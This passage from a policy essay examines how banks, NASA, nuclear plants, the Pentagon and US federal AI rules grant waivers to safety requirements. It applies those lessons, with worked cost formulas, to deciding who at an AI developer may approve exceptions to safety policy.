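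Credit Suisse's oversight committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again in March 2021. The bank failed to reduce the risk after the first meeting. It tried to move Archegos to margins that would rise with its positions, but did not do so before the default, and nobody took the matter above the committee in time. Hetzner (2021) reported in *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss* that senior management did not know about the exposure until the collapse. Days before the collapse, the bank returned $2.4 billion in collateral to Archegos, according to Bloomberg.

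Senior managers might also have found out from quarterly risk reports. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* pointed out that US rules for swap dealers require a board or chief executive to review a risk report every quarter. The bank's chief financial officer also ran the two subsidiaries that held the trades and sat on the committee that handled such risks for the whole group. It was not publicly known who was responsible for the quarterly reports.

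The lawyers found that people had ignored a danger the bank's systems had identified. They found no fraud or missing controls. Bloomberg reported that Credit Suisse punished 23 people, nine of whom lost their jobs, and recovered about $70 million in pay. But the breaches had been able to continue without anyone signing anything. If breaches stand by default until someone acts, a polite committee can leave them in place for months. With the opposite default, the bank would have had to stop new trades with Archegos on a fixed date unless a named person approved an extension. The Thursday company could apply the same rule by automatically switching off biology answers in the untested languages on day 22.

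### Lehman Brothers raises its limits

Lehman Brothers had a firm-wide limit on risk, which it called its risk appetite. Lehman's *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005) defined this as the revenue the firm was "prepared to lose" in a year. Lehman compared its risks with the limit every day. According to testimony published by the House Financial Services Committee (2010), Lehman told its main regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that the limit was a "binding constraint" that "could not be exceeded under any circumstances".

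Anton Valukas, the lawyer a court appointed to investigate Lehman's bankruptcy of September 2008, found that the firm had "repeatedly exceeded its own internal risk limits and controls", CNNMoney (2010) reported. Much of this happened in 2007, when Lehman decided to "double down" on risky investments as the market for subprime mortgages got worse, according to International Business Times' *As crisis grew, Lehman exceeded own risk limits*. It hoped to profit by buying while others were selling.

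Lehman raised its limits when it exceeded them, Valukas told Congress in a hearing covered by Courthouse News. There were so many increases that *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) has a separate appendix on how some of them were calculated. Raising a limit can be legitimate, since a firm that has grown can afford to lose more. But a limit that rises whenever the firm reaches it doesn't constrain anyone, and after each increase the daily comparison would again have shown that Lehman was complying.

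Lehman's risk officers were in a weak position to object because in 2006 and 2007 their department reported to the head of a business line instead of directly to senior management. OpenAI's recent decision to put its safety teams under the vice president of research raises a similar concern, although a research leader is further from sales targets than the head of a trading business.

### Does the risk officer's position matter?

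Three disasters can't show what usually happens, because reports rarely cover banks that refused a dangerous increase in a risk limit and avoided a loss. Several studies have looked at larger groups of banks.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) scored the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk functions. Companies with high scores in 2006 had less risk of severe losses in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. The pattern also held across 2000 to 2008, after adjusting for size, profitability and the chief executive's pay incentives. The later journal version extended the period to 1995–2010 and found that companies with higher scores had a lower risk of extreme losses and higher returns on assets.

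Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined how US banks' stock returns between July 2007 and December 2008 varied with whom the chief risk officer reported to. Shares in the 85 banks with data on this reporting line lost 26% on average. With other differences held constant, banks whose officer reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than other banks, and those whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower.

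Those are large effects, but they come from very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had an officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. A couple of unusual banks could have changed either figure substantially.

Aebi and colleagues found that having the risk officer on the executive board made no clear difference to banks' returns. Banks with a risk committee did worse, but the gap was smaller when the committee met more often. On the paper's main estimates, a committee would have had to meet six or seven times a year to close the gap, and the average was about four. Independent directors did not help either, and in some of the calculations banks with more of them did worse. The researchers' explanation is that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders wanted. A director can be independent of the chief executive and still want what the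 shareholders want, so an AI company that relies on outside directors to refuse exceptions should also ask whose interests those directors must serve.

Neither study can prove that a stronger risk officer makes a bank safer. Cautious owners may choose a strong risk officer and also avoid bad mortgages, in which case the bank would have done well whoever the officer reported to. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce this problem. Aebi and colleagues acknowledged they had no good way to rule it out. They also measured banks during a crisis, when cautious banks do better, and warned that the same arrangement might cost a bank money in normal years. Share prices measure investors' gains and losses and leave out most of the harm to everyone else.

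### What happened when the law required risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a better test possible because it forced some banks to create positions they had not chosen to have. Listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold for the committee to $50 billion.

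*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) summarises the rules. The committee must be separate from the board's other committees, have an independent chair, meet at least once a quarter and include someone with experience of managing risk. The chief risk officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the committee.

This double reporting line is a compromise. The officer needs the chief executive's support for day-to-day work, but can take a disagreement to the directors without the chief executive's permission. At the Thursday company, a safety officer with the same right could tell the committee on Tuesday that the staff readers were a poor substitute. Because the exception would last only three weeks, a committee that met quarterly would need a way to respond between meetings.

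Balasubramanyan and colleagues studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared the change in risk at banks that had to add a committee or an officer because of the law with the change at banks that already had them. They measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day and by its average loss on the worst 5% of days. They also compared banks just above the size thresholds with banks just below.

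The committees had no measurable effect on risk. In the first comparison there was weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased risk, and in the second there was no effect. The paper mentions a possible reason for an increase. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin had earlier found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a risk officer, and attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people feel freer to take risks once they have done something responsible. A product team might likewise worry less about a missing test because the company has a safety officer.

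These results conflict with the earlier studies less than they seem to. Ellul and Yerramilli counted even some chief credit officers as risk officers, so by 2008 every bank in their sample had one, and their index mostly compared how much power the officers had. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having an officer made a difference, but they could not tell from public filings whether the officer actually reported to both the chief executive and the committee. The double reporting line therefore remains largely untested. *Risk governance*, another study of US bank holding companies, found that performance improved where boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept. This suggests that what directors do matters more than whether a committee exists, although the finding is again a correlation.

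The combined evidence is a reason not to expect much from a new title or committee at an AI developer. It moderately supports letting the safety officer report to the board, and somewhat more strongly supports giving the officer real power.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

Banks can check their risk models against their actual losses. There are about 250 trading days in a year, so a bank with a sound VaR model at 95% confidence should lose more than its VaR on about 12 of them. If it does so on 40, the bank learns within a year that the model is wrong. An AI developer can't check its estimate of the chance that its model will help cause a biological attack in the same way. It would expect a year without an attack whether the chance were one in a thousand or one in twenty.

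Some AI safeguards do produce numbers that a company could treat like a bank's limits. The Thursday company could require staff to read 99% of biology conversations in the untested languages within an hour. If the figure fell to 90%, the company would know that day that it was in breach, and a risk officer could decide what to do. The figure would only show whether staff were keeping up with the reading, not how many dangerous answers they had failed to recognise.

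A bank bears much of the loss when it grants a bad exception. Credit Suisse's managers therefore had a strong reason to enforce its risk limits, but they failed to, and the bank lost $5.5 billion. An AI developer would bear little of the harm from a misused model, so its executives would probably need stronger controls than a bank's to enforce their safety policy equally well.

Banks also answer to supervisors, who can examine their records and order changes. US law makes the Federal Reserve responsible for applying stricter rules to large bank holding companies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Holding Companies* explains. Supervision didn't prevent Lehman's collapse. Valukas thought the SEC could have used its supervision programme to force the firm to act, and the agency's chair, Mary Schapiro, admitted that the programme was "never adequately staffed", Courthouse News reported.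 The government bodies that now watch AI developers are newer than the SEC was when Lehman failed, and they compete with the developers for scarce specialists.

Banks have failed often enough for researchers to compare dozens of them in a single crisis, but the results are still uncertain. AI companies have published only twelve safety frameworks and disclosed few exceptions, so it could be many years before anyone can test statistically whether an AI company is safer when its safety officer reports to the board.

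## How spaceflight, nuclear power, defence and federal AI rules handle waivers

Several parts of the US government have detailed written rules on who may waive a safety requirement. NASA's record also shows how such rules can fail. The agency lost two space shuttles and fourteen people, and the inquiries into both losses examined how its managers had granted exceptions.

### Six waivers before Challenger

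The shuttle Challenger broke apart about a minute after launch on 28 January 1986. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed.

In June 1985, engineers took apart a booster joint from an earlier flight and found that the first O-ring had never sealed and that gas had eaten into the second. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a "launch constraint" on later flights. NASA defined this as a requirement to solve the problem before the next launch or show why it would not recur on that flight. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Mulloy waived the constraint six times in a row and then again for Challenger.

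Mulloy had both imposed the constraint and waived it. He told the commission that he understood a constraint as a duty to present the latest damage before each flight and show that it was within past experience. He also relied on a stronger leak test as a substitute safeguard. He believed the old test could miss a bad seal, so NASA had raised the test pressure. But the test blew holes in the putty that kept hot gas away from the rings, which probably made the damage more common. As NASA raised the pressure in two steps, the share of flights with damage in that kind of joint rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

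The constraint came from damage to a nozzle joint, but Challenger's leak was in a field joint, which had a different design. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if NASA's analysis had been wrong about one joint, it was suspect for the other. The analysis had predicted that a sealed ring could lose at most 0.090 inches, but the ring in the nozzle had lost 0.171. Refusing the waivers would have kept the shuttle on the ground regardless of which joint was at fault.

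NASA's rules required Mulloy's project to report launch constraints to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the official above him, knew about this one. Aldrich could also have learned of the damage through the system for reporting anomalies, but he later found that the booster project had not classified it as an anomaly. Senior managers might reasonably have accepted the explanation for one waiver, but they never saw the list of six for the same fault, which would have shown them that nobody had fixed it.

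### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, heard that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that the cold would make the rubber rings too stiff to seal the joint in time. On the coldest previous launch, with the rings at 53°F, gas had got past a ring and blackened the grease behind it. On a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.

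George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that NASA might not be able to fly until April. Their doubts had some basis, since gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers most worried about the cold, could not quantify the danger.

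Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague repeated their objections. Then Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision to recommend the launch. Mason testified that the comments from Marshall made little difference to him, but the commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer".

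Lund's explanation was that the burden of proof had changed. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that the boosters were ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove that the joint would fail. The Thursday company could easily make the same mistake by requiring its testers to show that the filter fails in Portuguese. They would lose the argument because they have not yet tested it in that language.

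Mulloy did not think he needed a waiver to launch in the cold, because no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joint. His manager decided not to take the dispute any higher. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy telephoned Aldrich, the senior manager, because the weather at sea was outside a written limit and the rules required them to discuss it. Mulloy told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings, so Aldrich did not hear about the threat to the crew.

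### Columbia and the technical authority

After Challenger, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters. The office lacked direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere still got their funding from the programmes they checked, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Shuttle managers could decide how much safety work to "buy".

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles so often over 22 years that managers saw the strikes as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to argue that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence that could have shown it.

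The investigators also found that the shuttle programme listed 4,222 critical items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and that 3,233 of these, about three-quarters, had waivers. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a component, so many were probably unavoidable. But more than 36% of the waivers, over 1,100, had gone ten years without review. With so many waivers, few managers could have identified the dangerous ones.

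The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected above all that the shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and the waivers to those requirements. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation, told Warwick of the magazine Flight International, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the standards and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

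The proposed authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. These powers mattered as much as control of waivers. Mulloy's project had kept O-ring damage out of one reporting system by not calling it an anomaly, and an authority that could only rule on formal waivers would not have heard of it.

NASA first set up the new authority under its chief engineer, and the group monitoring its return to flight judged that this met the recommendation's intent, according to a status report published by SpaceRef. After the first shuttle mission in 2005, a new administrator moved the role into NASA's existing engineering departments. The people in the role kept their separate line of authority, but they were now closer to the projects they judged.

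The system still has that basic form. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* list three authorities, covering engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. NASA's administrator delegates this power through the chief of each field to named individuals, whose work is not paid for by projects. Under NASA's 2008 *Waiver Process*, a project submits its request to the technical authority at the level where it wants the waiver. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, the organisations that agreed to a requirement must also agree to waive it, unless they have formally delegated the decision. The next level up on both the project and technical sides must be told of the request promptly. For some software requirements, only headquarters can approve a change.

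When people's lives are at risk, NASA requires the technical authority to agree that the risk is acceptable, the astronauts or their representatives to consent to it, and the project manager to formally accept it. The manager remains responsible even if the technical authority has approved the risk.

NASA also tries to make it normal to request a waiver. *NPR 8715.3E*, its current general safety rules, calls asking for relief "both an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements". This is healthy, because a team comfortable asking for a waiver has less need to interpret a rule in its own favour.

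The separation is incomplete, however. According to NASA's software guidance, the director of each centre is responsible for all its projects and also appoints the person who approves waivers from the software rules.

The main lesson for an AI developer is that whoever owns a requirement should control exceptions to it and should have no launch date to meet. At the Thursday company, the risk team that wrote the rule about languages would decide whether to waive it and what "general release" means. This team would know what the rule was meant to prevent. A NASA engineer who blocks one project can usually work on another, and Congress funds the agency either way. An AI company, however, may depend on two or three models for most of its income, so even a risk team with a separate budget would ultimately be funded by revenue from the launches it can refuse.

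### The emergency rule at nuclear plants

An American nuclear plant runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with technical specifications that set conditions such as how many emergency pumps must work and how long the reactor may run while one is broken. Since 1983, a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), has let a plant depart from these conditions in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection.

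Suppose the specifications require a valve to stay closed while the reactor is at high pressure. A pipe breaks, and the crew can see no way to cool the reactor except by opening the valve. Under the next paragraph, 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve opening the valve before anyone does it. This is a shift supervisor who has passed the NRC's examinations and holds a personal licence. The supervisor does not need approval from the plant manager or the chief executive. If the crew departs from the technical specifications, the plant must tell the NRC as soon as practical and within an hour at most, and send a written report within 60 days.

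The regulation gives a great deal of power to a quite junior supervisor, for two good reasons. The supervisor knows more about the reactor's state at that moment than anyone who might overrule the decision. The company also has little to gain by abusing the power, because the supervisor can use it only to protect the public. For example, a company that is losing money because of a broken pump cannot use it to keep selling electricity.

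A plant that wants planned relief must ask the NRC either to amend its licence, which normally involves public notice, or to exempt it from a regulation. To get an exemption, it must show, among other things, that there is no undue risk to public health and safety and that special circumstances justify the exemption. Plants can make many smaller changes without approval, but only if the technical specifications stay the same and the change causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. They must record these changes and report them to the NRC at least every two years.

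The NRC can also amend a licence faster, without the usual notice, if the plant would otherwise have to shut down. The company must explain why the emergency arose and why it could not have avoided it. The NRC will refuse this shortcut if the company created the emergency by applying late. The Thursday team would probably fail that test, because it knew which languages the product supported long before Monday and could have asked for more testers or a later date.

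In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, so some details of these procedures may change. AI developers can still use the principle that the person on duty may break a rule at once to increase protection but must wait for someone else's permission to reduce it. An engineer who notices at 3 a.m. that a model is helping with an attack should be able to shut it down, even if company policy requires two managers to approve an outage. The company could require the engineer to report the shutdown to the safety staff within an hour.

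The line would be harder to draw at an AI company, because people can sincerely describe a launch as an emergency measure to protect the public. If criminals are using a rival's model to break into hospitals, a product lead might argue that defenders need the new model immediately, before its tests are finished. A reactor supervisor seldom has such an argument for ignoring a safety limit. An AI developer would do better to list the permitted emergency actions, such as withdrawing a model or blocking a type of request, than to rely on a general phrase about protecting the public.

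### Risk levels in US defence

The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, rates each risk as low, medium, serious or high, based on how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks, the executive who oversees a group of programmes can accept serious risks, and the top acquisition official of the service or agency can accept high risks. The official must accept the risk before the programme exposes anyone to it.

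The worst category, "catastrophic", starts at a single death or $10 million in losses. With the standard's suggested probabilities, the levels for such an accident are:

| Chance over the life of the item | Risk level | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand or more | High | Top acquisition official |
| Between one in a million and one in a thousand | Serious | Executive over several programmes |
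| Less than one in a million | Medium | Programme manager |

If the Thursday launch added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly attack, the request would go to the highest-level approver. If the product team estimated the chance at one in two thousand, it would go to the approver one level below, and nobody could show that either figure was wrong.

The standard has a better method for software, whose failures are also hard to predict. It rates software by how much control it has and how much harm it could do, and requires more design and testing work for higher ratings. If a programme has not finished the work for the most critical software, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The manager then has to pay for the remaining work or ask the top official to accept a high risk.

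AI developers could copy this directly. Thursday's request would go to the highest level because the language tests are missing, and nobody would have to guess the odds of an attack. The burden of proof would be on the people who want to proceed, whereas at Thiokol it fell on the engineers who wanted to wait.

The standard also ranks safeguards, with designing out the hazard first and procedures and training last. It advises against relying on procedures and training alone where an accident could be catastrophic. The Thursday team's staff readers are a procedure, and they would replace tests of an engineered safeguard.

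The Navy is stricter about submarines. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which began two months after the submarine Thresher was lost in 1963, grants few waivers. A programme manager who wants to adjust a requirement needs approval from both the organisation that owns it and the one that checks compliance. The Navy's separate reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident by 2003. Its director serves at least eight years, which is longer than most schedule disputes last. Training and steady funding probably contributed to this record, so it can't be attributed to the approval rules alone.

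Military programmes must also get formal agreement from a representative of the system's users before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. For an aircraft, that representative can refuse on behalf of the pilots. Most of the people an AI-assisted attack would harm are not the developer's customers, and no one at the company represents them.

### Waivers for the government's own AI

In 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It required federal agencies to apply minimum safety practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use and an impact assessment. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

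Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, in consultation with other officials, and cannot delegate the decision to anyone more junior. The procedure has four steps:

1. The officer assesses the risk of that system in its setting. The officer must then find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".
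2. Within 30 days, the officer reports the waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence to OMB.
3. The agency publishes a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it. An agency with no waivers or similar decisions in force must state that publicly.
4. The officer keeps a central list, reconsiders a waiver if conditions change significantly, and certifies every year that it is still valid.

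The yearly check would have caught the shuttle waivers that nobody had reviewed in a decade. Some agencies have added their own limits. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

The officer's independence is weaker. The same memorandum makes chief AI officers responsible for promoting AI in their agencies, and the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes them as "change agents and AI advocates". An agency can also give the job to its chief information officer, who may already be running the system that needs the waiver.

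Agencies have disclosed very few waivers. After the April deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported on the 28 agencies it had contacted. Most did not mention waivers, and the article identified only one in use, at the Department of Energy. That waiver excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the department had listed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

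Agencies reclassified systems more often than they issued waivers. The Department of Energy moved two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at another laboratory out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, which also exempted them. Some of these changes were probably right, since an office tool like Copilot is seldom used to decide anyone's rights. But FedScoop found three reclassified systems and one waiver, so counting only waivers would miss most of the decisions that released a system from the rules.

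Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions, so the public could not tell whether their systems complied.

M-25-21 does anticipate reclassification. An official who decides that a use it presumes to be high-impact is not must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the officer can reverse the decision at any time. Agencies must publish summaries of these decisions and of waivers. M-25-21 is looser about pilot projects, which are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them. Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been too large to qualify, since anyone with the free app could soon use it.

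An AI developer should keep a single register of the same kind, covering both waivers and decisions that a rule does not apply, and should state publicly when it is empty. Publishing an entry immediately could be dangerous, though. If the Thursday company announced that it had not tested its filter in Portuguese, attackers would know which language to try. The company could send the entry to its board on the day of the decision and publish it once the tests were finished.

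## Dividing the authority by severity and urgency

A company can send different exceptions to different approvers. It could let a safety officer decide whether a test may finish three days late, but require the board's approval to publish a model's weights before the testers have finished. Banks already divide authority by the size of a breach, and the Pentagon divides it by the severity of a possible accident. An AI developer would have to consider how much harm an exception could do, whether the company could undo that harm, and how soon someone has to decide.

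| Request | Can the company undo it? | Who might decide |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down a model that is helping with an attack, although the rules require two managers to approve an outage | Yes | The engineer on duty |
| Finish a test three days late while the launch waits | Yes | A safety officer |
| Launch with staff readers in place of finished tests for three weeks | Partly | The chief executive and two outside directors |
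| Publish a model's weights before the tests are finished | No | The whole board |

The third request is the Thursday launch. The company can switch that model off in minutes, but it can't take back a dangerous answer that a user has already copied. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among OpenAI's criteria for choosing which capabilities to track, but OpenAI doesn't use that criterion to choose who approves a launch.

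Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a full set of levels like this. However, Anthropic sends decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk arguments to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI has a fast-track process for sudden dangers.

Urgency should lower the level of approval only for actions that increase protection, as in the emergency rule for nuclear plants. If the directors can't meet by Thursday, the launch should wait. However, a good answer that arrives too late can be useless. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, treats the timeliness of decisions as one aspect of human fallibility.

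### When the board is worth waiting for

Suppose a team wants to continue a large training run before its new monitoring system is ready. An executive could answer today. The board would take longer but approve fewer dangerous requests. Let *q* be the chance that the exception is unsafe, *H* the harm if it is, *L* the loss from refusing a safe exception, and *c* the cost of each day of delay. Moving the decision from the executive to the board pays when

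*q* × (fall in wrong approvals) × *H* > (1 − *q*) × (rise in wrong refusals) × *L* + *c* × (extra days)

The left side is the harm the board prevents, and the right side is the loss from wrongly refusing safe requests plus the loss from waiting for the board's answer.

The following figures are invented. The exception has a 10% chance of being unsafe. The executive would approve 40% of unsafe requests and the board 20%, so sending requests to the board lowers the rate of wrong approvals by 20 percentage points. The executive would refuse 5% of safe requests and the board 15%, so the rate of wrong refusals rises by 10 percentage points. If the company refuses a safe request, it moves its computers to less useful work and loses $20 million. The computers stand idle while the company waits for an answer, which costs $5 million a day, and the board takes six days longer than the executive to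 decide.

The left side is then 0.1 × 0.2 × *H*, or 0.02*H*. On the right, the wrong refusals cost 0.9 × 0.1 × $20 million, or $1.8 million, and the delay costs $30 million, for a total of $31.8 million. The two sides are equal when *H* is $31.8 million ÷ 0.02, or $1.59 billion, so waiting for the board is worthwhile only if an unsafe exception would do more harm than that.

If the board needed only one extra day, the right side would fall to $6.8 million and the break-even harm to $340 million. A standing committee of two or three directors who have agreed in advance to answer within a day could therefore usefully decide many requests that are too small for the full board.

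A delay in approval matters only if it holds up the work. The Thursday team asks on Monday, so a committee that answers by Wednesday would not delay it. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even harm would then be $90 million. Asking earlier would help as much as having a faster committee.

The answer also depends heavily on the chance that the exception is unsafe:

| Chance that the exception is unsafe | Break-even harm with six extra days | Break-even harm with one extra day |
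|---|---|---|
| 1% | $16 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 10% | $1.59 billion | $340 million |
| 30% | $523 million | $107 million |

The team that wants the exception usually supplies the evidence for this estimate. If the team persuades people that the chance is 1% instead of 10%, the harm needed to involve the board rises about tenfold, and nobody can prove that 1% is wrong. A company would do better to use the formula once, when it designs its levels, and then sort requests by facts that are hard to dispute. For example, a missing test could automatically send a request up a level, much as unfinished work on critical software does at the Pentagon.

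The formula must also count harm to the public. If the company counted only what its owners could lose, it would send far too few requests to the board.

### Two signatures and one briefing

The formula extends a model from an economics paper. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations where either of two people can approve a project with organisations where both must. Requiring both approvals lets through fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. The last term of the formula adds the time that extra levels of approval take, which the original model leaves out.

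Under their model, a second review is useful only if the organisation would reject a project when the two reviewers disagree. For example, a company gains nothing by asking its directors if it would launch over their objections once the chief executive had approved.

A second signature can add little protection if both approvers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly approves 40% of unsafe requests. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But if both have read the same briefing, a mistake in it may mislead them both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, both approve 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 28%. The second signature then prevents 12 wrong approvals per hundred unsafe requests instead of 24. If its drawbacks are the same in both cases, the harm from a wrong approval would have to be twice as large to justify it as when the errors are independent.

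The two approvers are also more likely to make the same mistakes if one chose the other. Sah and Stiglitz compared an organisation where the senior person picks both successors with one where each person picks their own. When the senior person picked both, the successors were more often both competent or both incompetent. A chief executive with poor judgement may well pick a second signatory whose judgement is also poor.

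In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that several senior managers should review the safety case for a training run, and that each should be able to veto it, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported. They would include a research department head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If three such people made independent errors at the rates above, only 6.4% of unsafe requests would get past all of them, though they would also refuse about 14% of safe ones. But their errors might not be independent, because all three would read the same safety case, and two of them could be a manager and a subordinate, since OpenAI's safety teams answer to a vice president of research. The share of unsafe requests approved would probably be well above 6.4%, and could be as high as 40%.

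*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first edition of OpenAI's policy, proposed requiring four groups to sign off on any risky launch. It argued that such a rule would have prevented the Challenger launch, where engineers could advise but not veto. That is doubtful, because Thiokol effectively had a veto and its managers gave it up. The engineers would have needed a veto that their managers could not withdraw.

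The second approver could become more independent with little extra work, by reading the raw test results before the executive's summary and spending an hour with the testers without the product team present. Both would probably help more than adding a third approver who reads the same summary.

### Any level may stop work

Some American laboratories and nuclear sites let anyone stop work. At Hanford, a former plutonium plant in Washington state, the US Department of Energy's *Stop Work Policy for Hanford Site Contractors* gives this authority to every employee, whichever contractor they work for. Workers don't have to be sure of a danger. The site's *Hanford Stop Work Procedure* also lets them stop to clarify an instruction or propose an additional control.

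*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project (2025)* proposes something similar for a single national project to build highly advanced AI. Technical staff and leaders could each order an emergency pause, but training a new model would need approval from a smaller group, a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress.

People may also use the right to stop too rarely. Safety+Health, a workplace safety magazine, reported that workers held back because they feared being punished or ostracised, did not want to contradict a supervisor, or knew another department would have to speed up to make up for lost production. An engineer at an AI company might face all of these pressures during a training run that hundreds of colleagues are waiting for.

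But one nervous employee could stop a project for no good reason, since people disagree about what is dangerous. The federal regulation behind the Hanford policy requires workers to use the right to stop work in a "justifiable and responsible manner", according to FindLaw's *Management responsibilities and worker rights and responsibilities*. False alarms are affordable if someone checks them quickly. At the hypothetical $5 million a day, a mistaken four-hour stop costs about $830,000. A company should accept that cost if even one stop in a thousand prevented $1 billion of harm.

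OpenAI's 30-minute rule for false alerts is a quick check of this kind. But the 30 minutes start with the alert, which OpenAI aimed to issue within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after detection, even if everyone followed the procedure.

Restarting a paused job needs a stricter rule than stopping one. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its paused jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. If a job was paused because it lacked a safeguard, restarting it without that safeguard is an exception and should go to whoever can approve exceptions of that severity.

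### Rules for granting exceptions

Nobody should approve their own request. Small companies may find this hard, because the person who wants the exception may be the only one who understands the safeguard, and almost everyone else reports to the chief executive. An outside director can decide instead, with technical help from another company's former engineer if necessary. OpenAI's proposed guidelines come close to breaking this rule, because the research leaders responsible for a training run are among its reviewers. This does little harm as long as every other reviewer has a veto. The Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网) reported that these leaders' performance reviews would also cover the safety case and the response to any incident. That gives them a reason to be careful, although the reviews will presumably also reward them for finishing the run.

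Every exception should expire on a fixed date. Expiry can harm customers, for instance if a hospital loses a feature because the testers are late. The approval should therefore specify what the company will do when the exception expires, and the company should warn customers when it begins. Routine renewal is a more serious weakness. Credit Suisse kept giving Archegos more time, and NASA waived the same launch constraint six times before Challenger. If each renewal needed approval from one level higher than the last, senior people would see a repeated exception even if nobody thought to mention it.

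If an approver doesn't answer by the deadline, the request should be treated as refused. Similarly, under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. But someone can acknowledge an alert without investigating it, so an approver should meet the deadline only by recording a decision under their own name. Refusal by default also lets a timid approver block a request without taking responsibility for refusing it. A missed deadline should therefore send the request up a level, as the safety staff's veto does, and the company should record it as a refusal by that approver.

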